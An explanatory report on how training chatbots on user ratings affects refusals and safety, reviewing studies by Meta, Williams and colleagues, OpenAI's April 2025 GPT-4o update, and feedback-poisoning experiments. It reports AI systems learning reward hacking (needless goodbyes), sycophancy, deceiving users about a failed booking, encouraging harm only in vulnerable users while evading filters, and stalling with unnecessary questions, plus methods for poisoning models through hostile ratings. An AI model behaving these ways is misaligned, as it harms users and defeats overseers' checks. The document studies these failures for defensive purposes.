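Shapira and colleagues tested the formula's main prediction, that behaviour moves in whichever direction the reward favours. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses increased, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

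That experiment was about agreement, and it selected among responses without retraining the chatbot. Approval training would probably remove refusals only where the reward model scores compliance higher. Several of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave direct refusals high scores when the user stated a malicious motive, and training on those scores should strengthen such refusals.

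### Meta's training on hearts

Meta trained a chatbot on users' approval, tested it on the public and reported its refusals before and after the training. Han and colleagues began with a million conversations from the Meta AI chatbot. They labelled the last response in each conversation 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. Hearts are rare, so they raised the share of responses with a heart to 10% of the data. Refusals almost always get a 0, whether or not they are justified.

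To reduce the anti-refusal bias of the resulting reward model, P[Love], the researchers tried to remove the examples that caused it with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They went back to largely unfiltered data and relied on a separate safety reward to keep the chatbot from learning the bias. In *WildReward*, by contrast, correcting a few hundred labels made a large difference. This may be because relabelling a mislabelled refusal gives the reward model evidence that refusals can be good, whereas deleting it does not.

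Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three used a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each request, the model wrote four responses, and the update made the one that scored best on the weighted rewards more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

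Choosing the best of four responses, as Chai's app did, has a stronger effect when each round of training builds on the last. Suppose the winner were picked by P[Love] alone, and complying always scored higher than refusing. A model that initially refused 95% of the time and learned to reproduce the winners exactly would refuse 81% of the time after one round, 44% after two and 4% after three. The safety reward and the KL penalty are meant to prevent this.

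In Meta's design, however, the safety reward offset P[Love] less directly than in the calculation above. It scored only responses to requests written to provoke harmful answers, while P[Love] scored responses to messages from the live product. If one of those messages called for a refusal, no safety penalty cancelled the advantage of complying. Meta relied on the model to apply what it had learned from the provocative requests.

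| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, each version received at least a million prompts. The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

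The figures on refusals are less clear. With a small weight on hearts, the chatbot gave more unsafe responses and refused fewer harmless requests, which is what a mild bias against refusing would produce. But tripling the weight did not increase unsafe responses further, and it brought false refusals almost back to their original level. The paper does not give the number of test requests. Distinguishing a 1.4-point difference from chance would have taken about 4,200 requests per version if each version answered a separate random sample, and fewer if all three answered the same requests.

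Even if the result is taken at face value, the odds of a safety violation rose by a factor of only 1.14, compared with 20 in the invented example. A safety reward seems to have suppressed most of the bias, but the experiment cannot confirm this because Meta did not train a version on hearts without that reward.

The helpfulness score fell more, by about 5% with the small weight and 16% with the large one. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim of a 28% gain in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The researchers also found that the chatbot had started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the large weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both retrained versions asked about half as many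 follow-up questions as the original.

This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by producing something that merely accompanies good responses. A stock refusal phrase is also a surface feature, but it accompanies a lack of hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness. That might stop the needless goodbyes, but protecting justified refusals would require a similar condition for safety.

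User approval can also influence a chatbot that wasn't trained on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Meta's researchers recommend using the score, together with checks on safety and other qualities, to stop releases that users would like less. A version that correctly refused more requests could score lower and fail such a check. If a company repeatedly chose between versions this way, its chatbot could end up making fewer justified refusals, even if no version was trained on hearts.

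### Training on users who reward harm

Meta's averages could hide a chatbot that behaves well with most people and badly with a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in an early controlled experiment that training on approval can produce such a chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users.

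Each round worked like a short product cycle. The chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers used KTO to encourage the best-rated responses and discourage the worst-rated ones. The retrained chatbot then held the next round of conversations. The experiment covered four situations:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
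| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | An apparently successful booking | To claim that a failed booking had worked |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some of the conversations about risky acts and politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse until the ratings stopped improving. Williams and colleagues did not report a refusal rate, but a chatbot that goes from discouraging drug use to recommending it has lost much the same restraint as one that stops refusing forbidden requests.

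At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for people discussing their problems, so the researchers ran a version in which only some users did. The chatbot was given a short description of each user, which made those who rewarded harmful encouragement seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

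The KL formula helps explain why being rare protected these users so little. It applies to each request combined with whatever information the model has about the user, so the preferences of the other 98% do not affect the odds for this group. Being in a smaller group only means that its members appear less often in training. A developer watching average ratings would notice little, because even if all of the 2% switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall share of thumbs-up would rise by only two percentage points.

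The chatbot needed some clue about whom it was talking to. The description of the users gave it an obvious one, but the result held when the description no longer called them gullible. A commercial chatbot can find clues in the conversation or in stored memories of earlier ones. In principle, it could learn to comply with people who write like users who reward compliance, while still refusing most others. A test that sends forbidden requests without any background would not detect this. Similarly, when the researchers ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on their retrained models, the scores often did not change. When only 2% of users had rewarded harm, the scores were the same as before training.

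### Why added safety data and filters did little

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix safety training into every round, using two public collections of comparisons between harmful and harmless responses. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

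A likely reason is that the safety examples covered different requests. The model could learn to respond well to those and still encourage a simulated user who wanted to take drugs, because nothing in the data made the two conflict. Meta also separated its heart and safety requests, so its training may have the same weakness. Its safety tests showed only a small change, but they would miss a problem in ordinary conversations unless they included similar ones.

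The other remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers gave the judge a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another variant, they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every situation, and their benefits did not reliably add up when the filters were combined.

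The filters failed in two ways. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the judge caught most of the openly harmful responses, but the model learned from the borderline ones that got through and then produced more harmful ones. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which the judge did not recognise as harmful. A filter that removes only clear violations might have a similar effect on refusals, because the model could still learn from partially compliant responses that reveal slightly too much.

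Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers let a retrained model reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the simulated results carry over

The experiment shows what training does with a certain kind of feedback, but not how many real people give it. The users were language models following instructions written by the researchers. Williams and colleagues call the set-up for advice on risky acts unrealistic, and they accept that many people seeking help would value a difficult truth over encouragement. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority would prefer encouragement.

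The models were also small by current standards. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to Llama. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The researchers had expected longer conversations to make the results worse, since a model would have more time to influence the user.

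Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same time, by Wen and others, that offers some support from real people. In it, training on human judgements taught models to mislead annotators about whether their factual answers and code were correct. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined a problem like the one in the booking task, where users approve of a response because they can't see that it failed. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a second model that read only the user's request and reaction. In a simulated customer service task, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge interpreted their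 reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the chatbot.

In a simulated shopping task, users knew whether they had received the right product, and the main difficulty was their politeness. An early version of the judge mistook remarks such as "thanks for trying" for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes, then slowly declined.

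Kongsilp measured task success, again with simulated users, and did not test whether the model learned to seek thanks. The experiment supports the narrower point that a user's reaction reflects only what the user knows. A developer who accurately reads a user's reaction to a justified refusal still learns nothing from it about the people the refusal protects. None of this later work repeats the 2% experiment with real users, so it neither confirms nor refutes the targeting found there.

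### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, approval training contributed to a visible failure in GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and completed the rollout the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

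The update added a reward signal from user ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, the company believed the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

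Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, the safety reward had a weight of 0.3, which was 30% of the total before the researchers added hearts. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.3 reduced the safety reward's share to 23%. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so the size of the effect in GPT-4o is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable response from users.

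The A/B tests were poorly suited to catch this fault because they relied, among other measures, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had also used to partly train the model. If users like being agreed with, agreeing with them raises both the reward in training and the test result. The tests would also miss a loss of justified refusals, since people who received the forbidden answer would have little reason to complain. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems of this kind even when the A/B tests look good.

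The documented failure in this episode was sycophancy. OpenAI's account contains no refusal rates from before and after the update, so the episode does not prove that ratings destroy a model's safeguards. The model's behavior, such as encouraging impulsive actions, resembles that in the simulated conversations about personal problems. This makes it more plausible that real users' approval can push a model in this direction. However, OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

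### Training on live interactions in 2026

By 2026, researchers had developed ways to train on users' messages without first turning them into ratings. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model often corrects itself once it has read the user's complaint. Their method shows the model the original request together with the user's next message, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its first response. For each token, the training signal is:

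A = log[P(token | request, next message) / P(token | request)]

Training makes tokens with negative values less likely and those with positive values more likely. If the user asks for a more formal email, casual words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values. If the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

Training on about 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, selected because they contained feedback, improved several models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the score on difficult mathematics and coding questions. None of these benchmarks measures whether the model still refuses requests it should refuse.

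The formula suggests that training would preserve refusals that withstand pressure from the user and weaken those that don't. Suppose a model begins its response to a forbidden request with "I can't" 95% of the time, and the user replies, "Just write it." If the model would still begin that way 95% of the time after reading the reply, the signal is zero and training leaves the refusal alone. If the figure drops to 60%, the signal is log(0.60/0.95), or −0.46, and training makes the refusal less likely, even for users who never push back.

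Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden preferences. They acknowledge that this can conflict with safety, because users may reward responses that break the rules, and that the method cannot distinguish well-meant from hostile feedback. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, after only 50 interactions the retrained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. The researchers suggest adding principles to the text that accompanies the user's message to guide how the model interprets the feedback, but they report no test of this on refusals.

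Wang and colleagues trained chatbots on reward models built with ImplicitRM, the method for learning from users who leave no rating, and ran the chatbots on safety benchmarks. But their simulated users followed existing labels, which for the safety data recorded how severe the harm in a response was. These users preferred safe responses by design, so the experiments didn't test what happens when real users dislike a justified refusal.

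Companies also now train models on live use. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions in cycles of about five hours. In an A/B test, code edits from an improved Composer 1.5 stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These figures concern the quality of the work, not refusals.

Cursor's experience suggests that approval training can make a model more reluctant to act. According to a summary of the company's post on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, the model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It also produced broken tool commands to avoid negative rewards. If users punish bad edits but not questions, asking a question is safer, and ΔR in the earlier formula is negative. With ΔR at −0.6 and β at 0.2, a model that used to attempt 95% of tasks would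 attempt only about 49%. The same could happen to a chatbot whose users punish wrong answers more severely than admissions of ignorance, although people did the opposite in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot whose developers did not retrain the model but chose between different instructions for it, using live data on whether people came back. Over eight cycles, no more than 0.04% of the messages from the versions they adopted violated safety rules, for example by offering an unrequested diagnosis. The developers rejected one version, written to keep conversations brief, because it was about five times as sycophantic as the version it ran against. Its retention was acceptable, so retention data alone would not have revealed the problem. The safety figures cover only mistakes in what the chatbot wrote, and do not show whether it declined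 the right requests.

### Why there are so few measurements of refusals

Of these experiments on real users' reactions, only Meta's reports how often the model refused before and after training. *RAW* (2026) offers a partial explanation. To compare two refusal policies in a live test, a company has to deliberately comply with some risky requests it would normally refuse. This is ethically difficult, and those requests are the ones where the two policies differ. Businesses that build on another company's model usually can't change how it refuses, and nobody can run a live test on a model that is no longer in service. *RAW* proposes using existing logs to estimate how refusals of risky prompts affected the users who received them.

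A developer can avoid these obstacles by testing in private, without users, whether training has changed a model's refusals. The developer sends the same forbidden and permitted requests to the old and new versions, many times each, and compares the answers. Meta measured its published rates of safety violations and false refusals on fixed sets of prompts, which did not require giving anyone a harmful response.

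## Whether repeated or coordinated ratings can steer a model

A user who gives every refusal a thumbs-down may want a different answer now, a chatbot that suits them better in future, or a model that no longer refuses anyone. A rating can help change the model for everyone, but it does little to change the current answer. How much one persistent user can influence the shared model depends largely on how the developer counts ratings.

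### What a thumbs-down can change

A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a thumbs-down does not change the current answer. If someone gives a refusal a thumbs-down, regenerates and gets an answer, random variation between responses is a more likely explanation than the rating, though the user may believe the rating worked.

Ratings can affect the model that everyone uses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reserve the right to use rated conversations to improve their models or products, but the company decides whether to train on a conversation and how to label it. Any effect arrives with a later version of the model, which can take months, or only hours at a company such as Cursor.

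The providers' terms describe ratings as material for improving products, not as instructions for the rater's own account. Chatbots usually adapt to individual users through memory, a feature that saves notes about a user or retrieves earlier chats and adds them to the text the model reads. The model's parameters are the same for everybody, but the text it responds to differs. A user who writes "I'm a nurse, so please stop refusing questions about doses" may get different answers in later chats because the chatbot can store that sentence. If the user also pressed thumbs-down, they can't easily tell whether the message or the rating changed the answers.

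Memory also makes ratings harder to train on. Suppose the chatbot, because of the stored note, gives detailed information about overdoses to the nurse, who presses thumbs-up. If the training record contains the question and the answer but not the note, the model learns to give that answer to anyone who asks. A shared model can also learn to treat users differently without any stored notes. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who rewarded it.

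### Whether users think the model learns from them

Some users may believe that a chatbot learns from their feedback as they use it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* includes this belief in a list of possible misconceptions drawn from a workshop, the researchers' own experience and earlier studies. The paper does not claim that every belief on the list is common, or even that every one occurs.

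They then looked for signs of such misconceptions in chat logs. The first version of the study, from 2025, examined 500 conversations about programming and put one in a category called "continuous training". The 2026 revision screened 11,429 conversations and found six in that category. The category covers users who asked for the "latest" version of a software library, as if the model's knowledge were always up to date. The researchers never counted users who thought that their ratings or corrections were teaching the model.

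Six cases are therefore almost no evidence of how common that belief is. Chat logs are also a poor place to look for it, because someone who presses thumbs-down to teach the model has no need to say so in the chat. Surveying people about what they expect a rating to do would be more informative.

The study did find users who expected the chatbot to remember them. In the logs, which date from April 2023 to May 2024, one user asked the chatbot to redo a programming problem from an earlier conversation, although it had no user accounts and no access to earlier chats. The same request would be reasonable on a chatbot with memory, and what a chatbot retains can depend on the product, the subscription and the settings.

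### How counting decides a persistent rater's influence

Suppose nine users each give a refusal one thumbs-up, and a tenth user gives the same kind of refusal 50 thumbs-down. Only 15% of the 59 ratings are positive, although 90% of the users approve. A developer can count every rating, count each user once, or choose a middle option by limiting how many ratings count from each user.

| Most ratings counted per user | Positive | Negative | Approval |
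|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| No limit | 9 | 50 | 15% |

A reward model trained to learn the share of good labels would score the refusal 0.15 or 0.90, depending on the limit.

Counting each user once discards useful information if the 50 complaints are about different faults. A nurse who uses a chatbot all day may run into 50 separate over-refusals and report each of them accurately, but with one vote per person, those reports together count no more than a single careless click. The developer could instead allow one vote per user for each type of request. This would preserve the nurse's reports on different subjects and still stop a user from voting 50 times on the bank email, but someone would have to decide which requests are of the same type.

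To apply any such limit, a developer must know which ratings came from the same person. Developers that separate feedback from users' identities for privacy, as Anthropic and Google do, have to apply the limit before removing the identities or keep an anonymous code for each rater. One person can also open several accounts, which makes their ratings harder to link.

Extra ratings matter most when opinion is nearly even. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) considers two groups of almost equal size that prefer different responses. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model (the KL penalty), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to always give the slightly more popular response. If 51 users prefer a refusal and 49 prefer an answer, one of the 49 can reverse the result by voting four times, making the count 52 to 51. The KL penalty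 makes the change less abrupt, but training still reverses direction.

Developers can also give more weight to ratings from users who seem reliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people responses from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to estimate how carefully they judge. This should identify people who click at random. It works less well for someone who judges recipes and computer code carefully but votes against every refusal, because the careful ratings would earn that person a high weight, which could then also apply to their votes against refusals.

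### Exaggeration under a mean and a median

Counting each person once stops users from gaining influence by repeating a rating, but they can still gain it by exaggerating. Suppose five users say how often a chatbot should answer a borderline question about picking locks, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Their honest answers are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80, and the developer uses the mean, which is 44. The user who wants 80 can report 100 instead, which raises the mean to 48, closer to what they want. The user who wants 20 can respond by reporting 0, which brings the mean back to 44. Both now have a reason to keep exaggerating, because if either one returned to an honest answer, the mean would move further from what that user wants.

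The median is the middle value, in this case 40. If the user who wants 80 reports 100, the median is still 40. If they report less than 40, the median falls, moving further from 80. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so nobody gains by lying, provided each person prefers results closer to their own ideal.

A user can't make a single thumbs-down more negative, so the main way to give it more weight is to repeat it. Taking the median of all the ratings doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example, 50 of the 59 ratings are negative, so the median is negative too. The developer has to reduce each person's ratings to a single value before taking the median.

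The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If three of the five users mildly prefer caution and the other two urgently need the information, the median rating favors caution. With a mean, people with a strong need can move the result by giving more extreme ratings, but so can people who pretend to have one.

Users can exaggerate in other ways when they compare responses. Kim and colleagues show that standard RLHF, without the penalty, amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a response earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three users rank partial compliance first, full compliance second and refusal last, while two others swap the first two. Partial compliance gets eight points, full compliance seven and refusal none.

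The two users who want full compliance like refusal least. If they pretend to prefer it to partial compliance, partial compliance loses two points and full compliance wins seven to six. A developer who saw only these votes would conclude that some users had become more tolerant of refusals.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting rules, suggests methods that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averages. One is to look for the response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In the example, partial compliance beats full compliance by three votes to two, and the false ranking doesn't change that.

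### What strategyproof training can guarantee

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each rater compares a fixed set of responses and cares about how the finished model behaves. Under that assumption, two existing methods for combining preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

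A small example from the proof shows how this kind of manipulation works. One user values only detail and another values only caution (both labels are added here). Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no caution.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the user who wants caution | 0.5 | 0 |
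| Honest total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first user pretends to dislike caution | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With honest ratings, training favours response A. But the user who wants detail can rate responses as if they disliked caution as strongly as they like detail. This pretended dislike cancels the other user's real preference for caution, so training switches to response B. The dishonest user gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5.

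A training method that fully prevents this can serve raters much worse as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit (a tenth with ten raters). The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or choose only between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve the group badly, because the others may disagree with that voter or both options may be poor. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating what people want.

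The researchers then relax the requirement. Their alternative estimates each person's preferences separately, and the uncertainty of each estimate. It takes the median across people for each feature of a response, then chooses the model that does best in the worst case that the remaining uncertainty allows. Raters can still gain by lying, but the limit on the gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so halving the limit takes four times as many. As the number of people and the number of comparisons per person both grow, the result approaches the best one for the group.

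This approach fits chatbot ratings poorly. It needs many comparisons from each identified person, but most users seldom rate anything. One part of the bound on the method's error also grows with the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each person has to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises about a thousandfold.

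The guarantee also assumes that a model can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without reducing caution. That may be reasonable for length and tone, but it is doubtful for a forbidden request, where the details make the response dangerous.

Another way to remove the benefit of exaggeration is to ignore the strength of preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a method is strategyproof if, for every decision the model faces, it reduces each person's preferences to a vote for or against an option and lets the votes decide. They assume the developer already has a report of each person's preferences, and don't address how to estimate those preferences from clicks. As with the median, a narrow majority that cares little can outvote people with a great deal at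 stake.

They also analyse random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their report matters only if they are picked, and then an honest report gets them what they want. Over many draws, each group's average influence is proportional to its size. Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to reproduce this rule exactly, because populations with different first choices can produce the same totals. Their own method estimates which group sizes are possible and limits how much a group can gain through manipulation, based on the group's share of the population.

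Giving each group of users influence in proportion to its size is appealing in matters of taste, but it is a bad way to decide on refusals. If 10% of users want the fraudulent bank email and the model's behaviour matches that share exactly, it writes the email in one attempt out of ten. Someone who keeps regenerating the response then has a 65% chance of getting the email within ten attempts.

These methods give people little or no reason to misstate what they want, but none of them can protect a justified refusal from honest ratings. Someone who wants the bank email and votes against the refusal is reporting their preference accurately, and the bank's customers do not get to vote.

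### An experiment with hostile ratings

Feedback poisoning means giving ratings to change what a model learns rather than to report an honest view of a response. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this using only a chat window and rating buttons. The simulated attacker could choose what to ask and how to rate the responses, but could not write the responses or access the training system.

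The researchers, most of them at MIT, worked mainly with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them hostile and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The attacks were meant to make the model assert false facts about an invented animal, repeat fake financial news, or write code with a security flaw. Most of the training used KTO.

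| Target | False or insecure option chosen in a two-option question | False or insecure content in open-ended responses |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51–65% | No lasting effect |
| Fake financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model had chosen the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the fake news 34% of the time. These are large changes, but random guessing would pick the wrong option half the time. The lower figure for the animal and the figure for code in two-option questions therefore show that the model had lost its preference for the right option, but not that it had firmly adopted the wrong one. The fake news result, by contrast, is well above chance.

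The model barely adopted either kind of falsehood when answering open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary use. It went back to its original answers even with 5,000 training examples, 40% of them hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, false content appeared in 16% of responses. Insecure code was much easier to induce. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already does at times is easier than overriding facts it has learned.

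The researchers varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary examples in the fake news test. Most worryingly, success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples, not on their share. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time in two-option questions. The researchers explain that the hostile examples all push in the same direction, while the ordinary ones are about other subjects and do nothing to cancel them. The 572 corrected labels in *WildReward* had a large effect for a similar reason.

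The attacks left the model's general ability almost unchanged. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across school and university subjects, stayed around 60% in the experiment with the invented animal and did not decline meaningfully in the others.

The evidence is weaker for other training methods. When the researchers repeated the animal test with DPO, the false claim appeared in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended responses. They describe this as comparable to the effect under KTO, but both rates are far below 51–65%. The result suggests that DPO is also vulnerable, and that the choice of method may matter considerably.

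The experiments also treated every rating as a separate training example, regardless of who gave it. The paper describes the attacker as a single user, who would have to supply all 100 or 200 hostile ratings. If a provider counted only one rating per user on each subject, the attacker would need about one account per rating. Commercial providers may have other safeguards, which the researchers could not test.

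### Whether the result applies to refusals

Hillel and colleagues did not try to remove refusals of harmful requests, where the effect could be stronger or weaker. Only the attacker gives feedback on an invented animal, but many people receive refusals, so honest ratings could in principle outweigh hostile ones. In practice, people who accept a refusal seldom rate it, and most ratings of refusals are low. Ordinary feedback might therefore strengthen the attack instead of diluting it.

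Reducing refusals is also easier in one respect than teaching a model a false claim. Attackers can approve a false claim only after the model produces it, but the model already produces refusals that they can rate thumbs-down. However, making one refusal less likely doesn't determine what replaces it. The model may refuse in different words or comply partially, and attackers can reward full compliance only if it occurs.

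The result for insecure code suggests that borderline refusals are the most vulnerable to hostile ratings. If a model answers a request in three attempts out of ten, hostile raters can both punish the refusals and reward the answers. Many such refusals are over-refusals, so losing some of them might improve the model. A refusal that the model gives nearly every time should be harder to remove, for the same reason that the KL penalty protects it in the earlier calculation. None of these experiments used hostile ratings of refusals, so this remains a prediction.

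### Coordinated campaigns

A limit on ratings per user doesn't protect against many people acting together. Suppose 90 ordinary users approve of a refusal, and 500 others follow a call on social media to give it a thumbs-down. Approval is 15% whether the developer counts ratings or users, and the median is negative either way. If 10,000 people received that refusal, the campaigners are 5% of them, but 9,410 recipients gave no rating. A developer could correct for this by asking a random sample of recipients to rate the refusal, instead of relying on those who choose to.

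Coordinated ratings can be honest. Programmers might organise to report that a chatbot refuses harmless questions about killing processes, and every one of them could be describing a real fault. Coordination becomes feedback poisoning when people try to change the model by downvoting responses they don't object to, or refusals of requests they never needed answered, but the clicks look identical in both cases.

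The research described here includes no example of a real campaign. Hillel and colleagues created their hostile ratings themselves, and the work on strategyproof training is mathematical. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 isn't an example either, because OpenAI attributed the ratings' likely role to users' ordinary liking for agreeable responses. It is therefore unknown how a campaign against refusals would affect a commercial model. To measure the effect, a provider would have to disclose how many such ratings it received, how many it used in training, and how often the model refused the same requests before and after.

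## How developers keep justified refusals from being trained away

No way of combining ratings can protect a justified refusal from users who honestly dislike it, so someone who knows the policy has to step in. Developers can do this when they convert ratings into training labels, calculate rewards, choose which responses to encourage in training, or test the model before release. Each safeguard also has to allow for fair complaints about over-refusals.

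### Checking the refusal before the rating counts

As the earliest safeguard, developers can have a judge model check each disliked refusal against the policy before the rating enters the training data. If the refusal was justified, they drop or reverse the label. A similar check in *WildReward* made a large difference, although it corrected only 572 labels.

Some evidence suggests that better labels also lead to a safer chatbot. Pan and colleagues trained chatbots on reward models built from noisy labels, with and without corrections based on a small set of clean labels. On FFT, one of three safety tests, their correction raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.287 to about 0.52. The comparison covers only safety scores, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot also refused harmless requests more often.

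The judge has to decide whether the response is a refusal and whether the policy called for it. The first decision is easy. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judge models checked translations and summaries of criminal-court material for refusals. Their agreement was about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The second decision is harder. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), people and an automated system each decided what kind of response several thousand requests should get. People agreed with 85% of the automated decisions to answer and 90% of the decisions to refuse outright. A judge with similar accuracy would fix many labels and introduce some new errors.

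### When the judge refuses too much

Most judge models have had safety training, so they may share the excessive caution they are supposed to detect. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test set for over-refusals, found that judges reacted to single words. A judge could label a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal as toxic because it contained the word "illegal". If a chatbot refuses that question and a user complains, the same kind of judge will label the refusal as justified.

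Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that judge models rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Some of that difference is welcome, since users undervalue justified refusals. But a judge that favours ethical refusals in general will also favour unjustified ones.

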